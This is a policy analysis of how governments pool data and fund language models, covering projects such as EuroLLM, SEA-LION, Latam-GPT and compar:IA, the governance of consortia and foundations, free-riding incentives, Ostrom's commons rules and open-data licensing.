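In July 2026 the Commission's translation department released its own language model, the EU Institutional LLM. It continued the pretraining of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, on Euramis. The department chose this over fine-tuning because it wanted to update the whole model, not just fit it to a narrow task. Part of the computing came from Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Bologna. EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale* records a grant of 50,000 node hours on Leonardo (one node hour is one of the machine's computers running for an hour).

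The aim was to help languages that the web covers poorly. In Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that many developers use, Latvian makes up 0.09% of the data, Irish 0.07% and Maltese 0.03%, according to the European Commission. Euramis has at least a billion tokens in each of the EU's smaller languages. A training set of four trillion tokens in Common Crawl's proportions would include about 1.2 billion tokens of Maltese. Adding Euramis would nearly double that amount but make a negligible difference for English.

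Slator (2026), a news service for the translation industry, reports that the new model beat the original Mixtral in every language tested. The test used EU institutional texts, which favoured a model newly trained on such texts. Mixtral 8x7B was also more than two years old by then, so beating it doesn't show that the new model is competitive with the best models of 2026. The new model already generates summaries for eSummary, the Commission's document service, where familiarity with EU terminology is useful.

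The licence lets anyone who has the model reuse and modify it, but only legal entities based in the EU can get it from the Commission. An Icelandic ministry that gave text to ELRC therefore cannot download the model from the Commission. Euramis also remains closed, although the Commission has published a translation memory of EU law since 2007.

The department has since released EU MMLU, a set of more than 1,000 exam questions that professional translators and students translated into EU languages without starting from machine output. The test is useful to every developer and cost governments far less than a model would have.

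### OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM has much broader backing. The EU helps fund it, and about twenty European universities, companies and supercomputing centres launched it in early 2025 to build open models for all the EU's languages. Its main difficulty is the shortage of text in most of these languages. In a progress report, OpenEuroLLM (2026) concluded that existing ways of collecting data couldn't solve this. It worked with the EuroLLM project to create a large multilingual set of synthetic (AI-generated) text.

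Synthetic text can provide more training data in Latvian or Maltese, but it can't add information that was missing from the model or documents used to generate it. A Latvian ministry's letters about pensions would add new facts and vocabulary. Generating synthetic text is still much faster than persuading a ministry to share its files, as ELRC's experience shows.

OpenEuroLLM also keeps a catalogue of possible training datasets and stores copies on several European supercomputers, so that each team doesn't have to download and document them again. Weather services do the same with Anemoi's datasets. By March 2026 the project and its partners had released small reference models of about two billion parameters. These models help researchers compare datasets and training methods and are not meant to compete with commercial assistants.

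EuroLLM, a separate project that also has EU support, has gone further with its models. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model of 22 billion parameters that covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others, including Arabic, Norwegian and Ukrainian. Its first training phase used 3.6 trillion tokens of web data, parallel text, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and code. The second used 400 billion tokens, with less web data and more multilingual text. Government translations probably account for some of the parallel text, but even if the developers had used every token in Euramis once, those tokens would have made up only 2.5% of the data in these two phases.

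### SEA-LION and Latam-GPT

SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from AI Singapore, a government-funded national programme. Its first seven-billion-parameter model, from late 2023, was trained on 980 billion tokens. About 58% was English web text, 9% Chinese and 13% Southeast Asian languages, including Vietnamese, Indonesian and Thai. Most of the rest was computer code and scientific papers. The text in regional languages came mainly from a public web crawl, and the list of sources did not include a government collection.

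Later versions start from open models by Meta, Google and Alibaba and train them further on regional text. One version, based on Google's Gemma 2, used about 200 billion tokens of this text. AI Singapore tests its models on SEA-HELM, its own benchmark for the region's languages, and they have scored well there for their size. Partners in neighbouring countries have helped with data and testing, but one government runs the project and pays for most of it.

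Latam-GPT is closer to a joint collection. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence leads the project and presented the model in February 2026. Universities, libraries, foundations and government bodies across Latin America helped gather more than eight terabytes of text, about as much as the Common Pile had before filtering. The developers used this text to further train Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on the region's history, culture and languages.

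Latam-GPT's eight terabytes of text came from many kinds of contributor and could include a great deal of government data or very little. The volume also doesn't show how much the model gained from the text. The fairest test would compare Latam-GPT with Llama 3.1 and a newer commercial model on questions about the region, such as Peruvian law or Paraguayan history. A large gain is far from certain, because in Norway's Mímir experiment the national library's collections added almost nothing to a model that already had good general training.

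### compar:IA

France's compar:IA, which the culture ministry launched in October 2024, collects people's judgments of AI models. A user types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the user chooses the better answer before the service reveals the models' names. By early 2026 the service had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, about nine-tenths of them in French. The ministry publishes this data for researchers and developers.

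Developers use such preferences in fine-tuning to make a model's answers more like the ones people choose. Similar American websites gather mostly English conversations, from which a developer can learn little about what French or Lithuanian speakers want. Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania have begun to use the French service in their own languages. Because the countries use the same software, their users' votes come in the same form and don't need to be harmonised.

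The incentive is also better than ELRC's, because users get two free answers at once and offices don't have to search their files. But people who choose to visit a government website to compare chatbots are not typical citizens, and their votes favor answers that look good, even if they are wrong. Users may also type in private details, which the ministry has to find and remove before it publishes anything.

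### Pools or joint projects

Few of these arrangements bring together data from several countries' public bodies under shared rules.

| Arrangement | Main sources of data | Pool of government data? |
|---|---|---|
| ELRC | National offices, crawled websites, other EU projects | Yes, but with few government contributors |
| Euramis | Translators in the EU's institutions | Government data, but from the EU and not from its member states |
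| Language Data Space | Whatever companies and public bodies offer | No, a marketplace |
| OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM | The web, synthetic text, books, code, parallel text | No, joint projects |
| SEA-LION | The web, code, existing open models | No, a national project with foreign partners |
| Latam-GPT | Libraries, universities, government bodies and others | Partly; the government share is unclear |
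| compar:IA | Users' prompts and votes on a state service | Yes, if the new countries publish under the same rules |

The language-model projects have good reasons to use other data. A web crawl supplies trillions of tokens without anyone having to sign a release, while ELRC found that even a willing translator might not find anyone who could authorise one. States have more often contributed computing power or money than text. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 people from 66 countries built BLOOM, an earlier open language model, and that the French government gave them time on a supercomputer. It also finds that most open models involve little outside collaboration until after their release, which is too late for a ministry to influence the training data.

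Euramis, the most successful collection here, was not built from voluntary contributions. The law required the EU institutions to translate, and a shared database saved their translators time by letting them reuse old translations. National offices could get something similar by adding one clause to their translation contracts that requires contractors to return every new translation memory. The offices would then have the data, but would still have to decide whether to share it.

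## Who decides and who pays

An office that has agreed to share its files still needs to know what it is agreeing to. Any pool that might train a model has to settle five things:

1. Who may join, and who admits newcomers.
2. What goes in, whether members must contribute, and who checks the quality.
3. Who may use the data: members, universities, companies or anyone.
4. What the pool trains, on whose computers, and who holds the weights.
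5. What happens when a member leaves, including to models that have already learned from its data.

Older pools dealt with only some of these issues. The IPUMS template of 2003 covers users in detail but was written before AI training was a foreseeable use of the data. Leaving a pool is also harder now, because deleting a member's file doesn't change a model already trained on it. Members therefore have to agree beforehand whether, when one of them leaves, they will retrain the model at once, leave the file out of the next version, or do nothing.

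The voting rule can determine whether a model is approved. Suppose each country has a 95% chance of approving a proposed model, independently of the others. If 18 countries must all agree, the chance of approval is 0.95^18, or about 40%. With IPUMS's 98 statistical offices, it would be under 1%. A two-thirds majority would almost certainly approve the same proposal, but it could also commit a country's records against its will. The sensible compromise is to let each member decide about its own data and let a majority decide everything else. A country that refuses would then keep its files out of the model without blocking it.

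### A consortium of states: the Alliance for Language Technologies

A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) is an EU legal form through which member states run a joint digital project. Ten countries, including France, asked for one on language technology in December 2023, and Greece joined the request in January. The European Commission then created the Alliance for Language Technologies through *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/458* (2024), with its seat in the French town of Villers-Cotterêts. The Alliance is a legal person in every member state. It can sign contracts, go to court and own intellectual property, so it could own a model.

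By December 2024 the Alliance had 17 members and eight observers, according to the European Commission (2024). Flanders had joined as the eighteenth member by June 2025, although Belgium as a whole was still an observer. Germany and Sweden had only expressed interest. Germany's absence is awkward because a German research centre had led the EU's collection of public-sector text.

Under the EU law on these consortia, member states must hold most of the votes. A state that contributes nothing can attend as an observer but can't vote. The Commission has no vote either, but it can veto actions paid for by EU programmes that it manages itself. The decision that founded the Alliance reproduces only the essential parts of its statutes. It omits the articles on votes and fees, so a citizen has to look for them in the full statutes.

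The money is easier to follow. Member states were to contribute about €25 million. The European Commission (2025) lists four projects under the Alliance, which cost €90.8 million together:

| Project | Cost (€ million) |
|---|---|
| LLMs4EU | 40 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 40 |
| LLM-BRIDGE | 6.8 |
| ALT-EDIC4EU | 4 |

Members' contributions would cover little more than a quarter of this, so the rest has to come mainly from EU grants. This dependence on grants gives the Commission's veto real weight.

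The published articles on closing the Alliance were clearly written with money in mind. An assembly of members can close the Alliance, and whatever remains after debts goes to the members in proportion to what they have paid in, or to a successor that continues the work. Members can't lose more than their contributions, and the EU isn't liable for the debts. But a language model can't usefully be divided in proportion to contributions. Members could each take a full copy, which would give the smallest contributor as much as the largest, or they could pass the model to the successor. The published text also doesn't require members to hand over data, so a ministry that ignored ELRC's requests can ignore the Alliance's too.

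### A foundation: Current AI

Current AI began at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million. According to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), the money came from the French and other governments, AI Collaborative (an initiative of the philanthropic Omidyar group), the MacArthur and McGovern foundations, Google and Salesforce. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) also lists the Ford Foundation as a funder. The partners hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, so they started with 16% of their target.

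Data is one of the three areas Current AI funds. The MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* says the aim is wider access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as media and healthcare. If Current AI divided its initial funding equally among the three areas and spent it over five years, data would get about $27 million a year. That could pay for a lot of record scanning and data cleaning in ministries that have never had a budget for either.

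A foundation can act much faster than a consortium because it needs no treaty and no parliament has to approve each grant. It can also work in countries that would never qualify for an EDIC. But supplying data doesn't give those countries a vote. Martin Tisné, who runs AI Collaborative, chairs Current AI's board, and the citizens whose records a grant makes available can't remove him. Google, one of the funders, would also benefit from more open data. Its gift may still be sincere, and publishing the board's votes on data grants would help outsiders judge.

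If a funder leaves, the data stays where it is, normally with whoever received the grant. This is an advantage over a central archive, but the data will soon be out of date if nobody pays to update it.

### A bilateral agreement: Japan and the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a US programme to speed up science with AI, begun by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and is combining its laboratories' supercomputers, datasets and robotic experiments in one platform. Japan became its first foreign partner on June 4, 2026, by signing a statement of intent.

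The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) sets out a plan for each country to invest $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams will bring together 12 American national laboratories and 12 Japanese institutions to work on subjects such as fusion, new materials and particle physics. All the money depends on future budgets. The sums reflect the computers, data, facilities and expertise each side contributes, according to Darío Gil, the American official in charge, so they aren't all cash.

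Japan and the United States settled how to share computers before settling how to share data. Researchers on joint projects may use the other country's computers on the same terms as its own researchers, according to slides from Japan's science ministry, MEXT, titled *日本のAI for Scienceの取組と米国の「ジェネシス・ミッション」との連携について* (2026). At the signing, the ministry's Yasuyoshi Kakita said that officials were still discussing how to handle and share important data, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026). Digital Today's *Japan joins US AI project Genesis Mission* reports that the executive order calls for standard rules on data access, intellectual property and export controls in such partnerships. Until those rules exist, the partnership is a joint research programme that does not yet pool data.

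Makoto Gonokami, president of RIKEN, Japan's largest public research institute, wants the partners to keep science as open as possible while protecting confidential information. In *Message from President Gonokami regarding the new Japan-US strategic partnership* (2026), he also describes the mission as a source of business opportunities, because many American AI companies take part. Their involvement makes the lack of data rules more important, since a Japanese laboratory would want to know whether a company on the American side can train a commercial model on the laboratory's measurements.

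Gil expected to announce more partners later in 2026 and said they would be strong allies that share American views on scientific integrity and democracy. If each one signs separately with Washington, the United States would choose who joins and would be the only country able to use everyone's contributions. Japan, for example, would still have no agreement with South Korea. Partners could ask for a clause that extends data access to all of them.

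### A declaration: the Kyoto Vision

In October 2026, 17 countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science at a forum in Japan. They include the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia, Chile and Kazakhstan, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Their ministers promised to widen researchers' access to scientific data, computing, experimental facilities and "super intelligence" tools, the declaration's term for advanced AI. The rest of the declaration covers new ways of funding science, such as prizes and rapid grants, and support for young researchers.

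Curry (2026), in *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold*, a post for the Research on Research Institute, finds the one-page text sensible but rather harmless and points out that it commits its signatories to nothing specific. Each government will decide which data to open, to whom, and when. The G8's Open Data Charter of 2013 had a similar weakness, though it at least required national action plans.

Declarations have some use because they are quick and let countries join that would never sign a treaty. Germany endorsed the Kyoto Vision after staying out of the Alliance for Language Technologies. An official who wants to release a dataset can also cite a minister's promise when a cautious colleague objects, but a laboratory can't plan a training run around that promise.

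| | Alliance for Language Technologies | Current AI | Japan–US partnership | Kyoto Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Consortium | Foundation | Statement of intent | Declaration |
| Who may join | EU states; observers have no vote | Funders | Two governments; others may get their own agreements | 17 governments so far |
| What goes in | Members' fees; data if they choose | Donations; grantees' data | Money, computing and facilities; data rules still open | Nothing binding |
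| Who may use it | Depends on the project | Depends on the grant | Joint research teams | Each government decides |
| What is trained | Assembly and project partners decide | Grantees decide, within the funders' aims | Joint teams decide, within agreed subjects | Each government decides |
| When a member leaves | Loses its vote; others carry on | Its donations end; data stays with grantees | The partnership ends | Nothing happens |

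### A joint AI laboratory for middle powers

Some researchers want governments to go much further and build models together. Their proposals are usually aimed at middle powers such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, which are rich and technically strong but can't match American or Chinese spending alone. Advocates compare the idea to Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments backed against American rivals, or to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European states have run jointly since 1954.

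*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, discusses a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced AI and spread it to countries that would otherwise go without. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, worked out a European version in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). It put the cost of the first three years at roughly €30–35 billion, mostly for computing, which is about 800 times the budget of OpenEuroLLM.

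The best argument for a joint laboratory is that it would protect governments if they lost access to a foreign company's model. A model that their own alliance controls would do this even if it were somewhat worse.

Critics argue that an open-weight model on a ministry's own servers provides much of the same insurance almost free, since nobody can withdraw a copy. Governments would also argue about where to put the laboratory and its contracts. The European Space Agency has long had to spread its contracts among members according to what they pay, which keeps finance ministries loyal but doesn't always pick the best supplier. Dividing work between countries can also cause delays. The Airbus A380 was about two years late, partly because engineers in Germany and France had used different versions of the same design software and the wiring didn't fit. A two-year delay would hurt an AI laboratory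 more, because models go out of date much faster than aircraft. Ho and colleagues add that an organisation that spreads powerful AI widely may also spread its dangerous uses.

Pooled government data is a weak reason to build a joint laboratory for general-purpose models, because such a laboratory would not be short of data. Even the whole of Euramis would have been a tiny part of EuroLLM's training data. Most of the laboratory's budget of tens of billions of euros would go on chips and electricity. Governments could pool data for flood warnings, crop diseases or rare illnesses at a tiny fraction of that price, and states already govern a specialised model together through ECMWF. A joint laboratory may still be worth having, but its advocates have to defend it on grounds of security and independence.

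### Free-riding, with numbers

Suppose ten countries each hold a file, such as records of crop diseases. Preparing a file costs its owner 6 units in staff time, legal checks and documentation. Once prepared, the file is worth 2 units to every country, including its owner. If all ten contribute, each gets 10 × 2 = 20, pays 6 and nets 14. Under open access, a country that withholds its file still gets the other nine and nets 18, while each of the other countries nets 12 because it has one file fewer.

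| How many other countries contribute | Net gain if a country contributes | If it withholds, open access | If it withholds, members-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 14 | 18 | 0 |

Under open access, a government is better off by 4 if it withholds its data, whatever the others do. If every government reasons this way, none contributes, and the ten countries together miss out on a gain of 140.

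Members-only access removes the temptation to withhold data, since a country that does so gets nothing. It creates a smaller problem at the start, because a country benefits from contributing only if at least three others do too. A founding agreement can solve this by taking effect only after, say, five countries have signed. The greater harm is to outsiders. If thirty other countries could each have gained 2 from every file, members-only access deprives them of 600, more than four times what the members gain.

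A compromise is for members to release a less valuable version of the data to everyone, for example one that is a year old or less detailed, and keep the full version for themselves. Let p be the share of the full value that the public version provides. A country that withholds its data then nets 18p, so contributing, which nets 14, is better as long as p is below about 0.78. At p = 0.7 every country still prefers to contribute, and the thirty outsiders get 420 of the 600. For a pool of n countries with these costs and values, the limit on p is (n − 3)/(n − 1). That is a third for four countries and nearly 0.9 for twenty, so larger pools can release a larger share of the value.

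Alternatively, a central fund could pay for most of the preparation. If it covers 5 of the 6 that preparation costs, a country spends 1 to gain 2 from its own file, so it will contribute even under full open access. The fund needs 50, and if the ten members pay equally, each nets 14 again. Members can still free-ride by not paying into the fund, but a missing fee is much easier to spot than a badly documented file.

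The most important assumption is that every file costs the same to contribute and yields the same benefit. Iceland's foreign ministry already kept its translations in good order, so contributing them was inexpensive. ELRC received few contributions elsewhere, which fits the open-access column, because offices could use eTranslation whether or not they contributed. Weather services seem to be an exception, but sending readings abroad costs them very little more because they need the stations for their own forecasts anyway.

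### What economists and computer scientists add

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti explain in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) why owners hoard data even though sharing it doesn't use it up. A firm that sells its data may help a rival put it out of business, so it keeps data that would be worth far more to society if others had it too. Ministries don't face that risk, but they may fear losing influence or being embarrassed by what a foreign researcher finds in their records.

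*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) studies the case closest to a training pool. Participants choose how many records to collect, each record costs something, and each extra record helps less than the one before. Suppose a country training alone would stop at 100 records because the next one isn't worth its cost. Ten identical countries that train together and all get the finished model would also stop at 100 records in total, because the next record is worth no more to each of them than to a country working alone. Cooperating saves them some money, but the model is no better than one country's.

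The proposed remedy is to give each participant a model whose accuracy depends on how much data it contributed. A participant that contributes little gets a deliberately weakened version, and each additional batch of records improves accuracy enough to justify the cost of supplying it. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this prevents free-riding without payments.

Giving countries a weaker version of a public-interest model when they contribute less data would be a strange rule, because the countries with the fewest records are often the poorest. Villagers would get worse flood forecasts because their government lacks weather stations. A pool could avoid this by judging contributions against each country's means, as ECMWF does with fees based on national income. The theory behind the rule also assumes that everyone can verify the records. A government could submit invented or copied data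 to get the full model, so checking contributions is as important as rewarding them.

### Ostrom's rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features these communities had in common, and these features apply quite well to pooled data.

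| Ostrom's rule | What it would mean for a data pool |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of members, users and datasets |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to costs | Fees according to income; different terms for weather readings and patient files |
| Those affected can change the rules | Contributing countries vote on new uses, including training |
| Monitoring | An auditor checks files and use |
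| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then a lost vote, then lost access |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | An agreed arbitrator, as in the IPUMS template |
| Outside authorities respect the group's right to organise | National laws allow the shared rules to apply |
| Nested layers | Hospitals or ministries decide locally, countries decide jointly |

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of shared natural resources in 2010 and found that the evidence largely supported the rules. Most of the cases were communities whose members could watch each other fish or irrigate. Ten health ministries can't watch each other in the same way, which makes the auditor's job more necessary and more difficult.

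Unlike a fishery, a dataset also doesn't run out if people take too much. Ostrom returned to this point with Charlotte Hess in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), which extends the approach to libraries, archives and scientific data. But members of a data pool can become unwilling to keep contributing. Something like this has already happened on the web. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that, within about a year, website owners who no longer liked the terms had closed off more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sources in C4, a widely used training set, to AI crawlers.

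*Commons-based Data Set Governance for AI* (2024), from the European think tank Open Future, recommends sharing training sets as widely as possible while keeping the restrictions that protect people and the resource, with trustworthy institutions to look after both. This is close to the partial release in the example of the ten countries. The recommendation also limits Ostrom's boundaries, because a pool needs to know exactly who its members are but needn't keep everyone else out.

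### One payer: the Demographic and Health Surveys

The United States started the Demographic and Health Surveys in 1984 and was their main funder for four decades. National statistical offices and health ministries interviewed families about births, child deaths, nutrition and household goods, using standard questionnaires. The programme carried out more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries and gave registered researchers free access to the anonymised records. Its archive is one of the largest pools of comparable government data on poor countries.

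Christopher Yeh, Anthony Perez, Anne Driscoll and colleagues (2020) used household survey records of assets in about 20,000 African villages to train an AI model that estimates wealth from satellite images. In countries whose data the model had never seen, its estimates explained about 70% of the differences in wealth between villages. Each country's survey thus improved the wealth estimates for its neighbours, which is the expected benefit of pooling.

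In early 2025 the US government froze foreign aid and then ended the programme's funding. The programme announced that it was on pause and couldn't answer requests for data, and fieldwork stopped in countries where surveys were under way. The Gates Foundation later provided about $25 million in emergency funding, mainly to finish surveys that had already begun. The old records survived, but the archive lost its secure supply of new ones. Without new data, a model trained on wealth data from 2020 gradually becomes unreliable for estimating current wealth.

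Depending on one large payer is dangerous. If a member that pays a share s of the budget leaves, the others must raise their contributions by a fraction s/(1 − s) to keep the total the same. They pay 11% more if the departing member paid a tenth of the budget, twice as much if it paid half, and five times as much if it paid 80%. The countries in these surveys are among the world's poorest, and no treaty required the United States to give notice, as ECMWF's members must.

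The arrangement was defensible. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared good often exists only because one large member wants it enough to pay for nearly all of it. This arrangement produced forty years of surveys with consistent questions, which is more than most committees of equal partners have managed, and poor countries got them without having to outbid anyone. But the payer also strongly influenced which questions the surveys included, and it could end them for reasons unrelated to their quality.

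UNICEF's household surveys, which began in the 1990s, continued and can fill some of the gaps. Over the years, statisticians deliberately aligned many of their questions with those of the American programme, so a developer can combine much of the data. A reserve worth two years of costs would have given the American programme time to find new funders. A donor that intends to pay for most of a pool could reasonably start by funding such a reserve.

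## Licences and conditions of use

Someone has to read the terms attached to every file in a data pool. A licence is written permission that sets out who may use data, for what, and on what conditions. It depends on an underlying legal right, so if the law already lets anyone copy a table, the ministry that compiled it can't use a licence to stop them.

### What a licence can govern in training

A company that trains a model on a ministry's research reports has to copy them. Copyright restricts copying, so a licence has most force at this stage, but the law may already allow the copy. Since 2019, EU law has let anyone with lawful access copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. Research organisations may do so for scientific research even if the owner has reserved it. A developer who relies on either exception doesn't need the licence, and so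 doesn't have to meet its conditions, including giving credit. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the most widely used open licences, interprets its own licences this way.

The trained model is much harder to control. If the weights hold no copy of the reports, the licence arguably doesn't extend to them. In November 2025 England's High Court found that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it didn't store them. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Given these conflicting rulings, a ministry can't be sure that any condition on adapted versions of its files will apply to models trained on them.

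A licence restricts a model's outputs even less. A model that explains a report's findings in new words uses facts and ideas, which nobody owns. The licence applies only if the model reproduces protected passages or a substantial part of a protected database.

A contract can go further by setting conditions whether or not copyright applies. People who sign one can promise to pay a fee, to publish the model or not to train on the data, and users of IPUMS census records make promises of this kind. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so if a user breaks it by posting the file online, it does not bind the people who download that copy.

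### Why the same file has a different status in different countries

Copyright law on government data varies widely. For example, a table of daily river levels compiled by a US federal agency has no copyright in the United States, because federal law excludes works by federal employees. The exclusion doesn't cover state governments or most contractors, and the federal government can still claim copyright abroad, so some agencies add a worldwide waiver. Even a private American company would struggle to protect the table, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that facts in a telephone directory are free to copy.

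In the EU the individual readings are also free, but a database right may protect the collection for 15 years by stopping others from extracting a substantial part of it. The right applies only if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2004 that money spent on creating the data doesn't count, so lawyers can argue about whether an agency that measures a river obtains its readings or creates them. An American agency doesn't have this right in the EU, because only makers based there qualify. Britain has kept its own version of the right.

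The EU's Open Data Directive of 2019 bars public bodies from using the database right to prevent reuse of their files. Rights that belong to others are a bigger problem. A ministry's report may contain a consultant's charts or a news agency's photographs, and the ministry can't license what it doesn't own. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) warns that the same limit applies to whoever compiles a training set. Not all the texts in Dolma, a large American collection, are openly licensed. Many people believe they are because Dolma's makers put an open licence on the collection, but that licence couldn't change the terms of the texts inside it.

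Public-domain status does not guarantee access to a copy. Baack and colleagues point out that many public-domain books exist only on paper, and that nobody outside Google has unrestricted bulk access to all those it has scanned. Some libraries gave companies exclusive rights to the scans in exchange for scanning the books. The *Draft Digital Omnibus report* (2026) by COMMUNIA, a European association that defends the public domain, estimates that such deals restrict the use of two million public-domain books. For a pool of national archives, these old contracts may matter more than any licence.

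### The main terms compared

The table lists four standard licences and one waiver, CC0, which owners use to give up their rights as far as the law allows. It includes the UK's Open Government Licence as an example of the many national licences.

| | CC0 | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY-SA 4.0 (share-alike) | UK Open Government Licence 3.0 | CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
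| Credit | Not required | Source, licence and any changes | Source, licence and any changes | The provider's own wording, with a link to the licence if possible | Source, licence and any changes |
| Terms for a changed or merged version | Any | Any that keep the credit | The same licence or a listed equivalent | Any that keep the credit | Must keep the credit and the commercial ban |
| Database rights | Waived | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed for non-commercial use |
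| Not covered | Patents, trademarks | Patents, trademarks, privacy | Patents, trademarks, privacy | Personal data, logos, others' rights | Patents, trademarks, privacy |
| After a breach | Nothing to breach | Permission ends, but returns if the user fixes the breach within 30 days of discovering it | As for CC BY | Permission ends | As for CC BY |

Developers should read the row on exclusions first. An open licence on a file of court judgments gives no permission to process the personal details of the people named in them, so a developer can comply with the licence and still break data-protection law.

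The ban on commercial use is also vague. Creative Commons defines commercial use as use primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. That probably covers a newspaper's flood map, and it might cover use by a public weather service that sells part of its output, as ECMWF does. A ministry that chooses this licence to keep out technology companies can therefore exclude its own partners too.

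### Combining three files under three licences

Three countries share a river, and each publishes its water levels. Country A uses CC BY, country B uses CC BY-SA, and country C uses CC BY-NC. A university wants to merge the files into one table, publish it, and let anyone train a flood model on it.

| Files merged | Licence the table can have | May a company train on it under that licence? |
|---|---|---|
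| A and B | CC BY-SA | Yes |
| A and C | CC BY-NC | No |
| B and C | None | – |
| A, B and C | None | – |

Country B's terms require the merged table to carry CC BY-SA, which permits commercial use, but Country C's terms forbid commercial use. The university therefore cannot write a licence that satisfies both, although each country meant to be generous.

The pool could keep the three files separate in the same folder, each with its own terms. Share-alike applies only when someone passes on an adapted version, so a public body could merge the files on its own computers and train a non-commercial model. Publishing the weights would bring the conflict back if a court treated them as an adapted version, because they would need both licences at once. The better solution is to ask C, which owns its file, to license it to the pool under CC BY and keep the non-commercial version on its website.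 A founding agreement could require every member to supply at least one version on the same open terms. Otherwise, a pool with ten different licences would have to check 45 pairs of them for conflicts.

Mixed licence terms are an obstacle in Europe. COMMUNIA's *The Digital Omnibus and open data risks for open projects* (2025) notes that many national licences are incompatible with Wikimedia and other open projects, though more public bodies have been moving to Creative Commons licences.

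Credits also add up, because each file in a merged dataset needs its own. If thirty countries each contributed 200 files with a 25-word credit, the full list would have 6,000 entries and 150,000 words, or about 500 printed pages. CC BY 4.0 and the British licence both allow a link to a page that holds the list, but someone still has to keep the list accurate through every merge and new version. France's open licence also requires the date each file was last updated. Old web pages are harder to handle because, as Baack and colleagues explain, software can easily detect a CC BY notice on a page but can't tell whether it covers the article or only a photograph in it.

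### Should companies get the data on the same terms?

Advocates of equal access usually argue that because taxpayers have already paid for the data, neither they nor the firms that employ them should pay again. This argument works well for a local company but less well in a pool, where most users come from countries that didn't pay for a given file.

Data doesn't run out when people copy it, but the servers that deliver it have limited capacity. *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus* (2025), by Paul Keller of the European think tank Open Future, reports that demand from AI developers is raising operating costs and straining the systems of many organisations that provide large volumes of data.

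The strongest argument for open licences is that restrictions also hurt people they weren't aimed at. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open software and data for development, argues that public-interest AI depends on openly licensed training data. If licences prevent a university from merging three river datasets, it may have no legal department to negotiate a solution, while a large company does. Restrictions aimed at large companies can therefore easily leave them with an advantage.

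The opposing argument is that giving everyone the same permission produces very unequal benefits. Open Future calls this the paradox of open, because those with the most computers and money can do the most with what is free to all. This is hard to dispute, since a national text collection is worth far more to a company that can train on trillions of tokens than to the ministry that published it.

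One of the weaker premises in the argument against openness is that the public loses what companies gain. The case of ERA5 gives this little support so far, although a company's free product could still undercut the public service that collects the data.

The argument for conditions also assumes that the public would get something back from companies. That depends on how badly companies need the data. Laws and ministry web pages are a tiny part of a large model's training data, so a company that faced a fee for them might leave them out, and citizens would then get worse answers about their own laws. Patient scans and records of rare diseases have no substitute, so a pool that holds them can set terms that companies will accept. The case for conditions is therefore strong for scarce data and weak for ordinary published text.

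*A Better Future for Science?* (Chaube, 2026) reports that Robbert Dijkgraaf, the new president of the International Science Council, asked members in Beijing in October 2026 whether open science is still right when AI systems can use the same data. "Are we being naïve?" he asked. Chaube thinks science should stay open, but with more thought about who benefits and who controls reuse.

### The EU's rule and the plan to change it

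Under the Open Data Directive, conditions for reuse must not discriminate between comparable categories of reuse, including across borders. A ministry may treat commercial and non-commercial use differently, but it may not give a domestic start-up better terms than a large foreign company that wants to use the same data for the same purpose. Most public bodies may charge no more than the extra cost of supplying the data. The Directive encourages standard licences but does not require open ones.

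In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to many digital laws. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that the package would merge the Directive and other rules into a single law, the Data Act. The merged text would make an exception to equal treatment for "very large enterprises", particularly the "gatekeepers" designated under EU competition rules for digital markets, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

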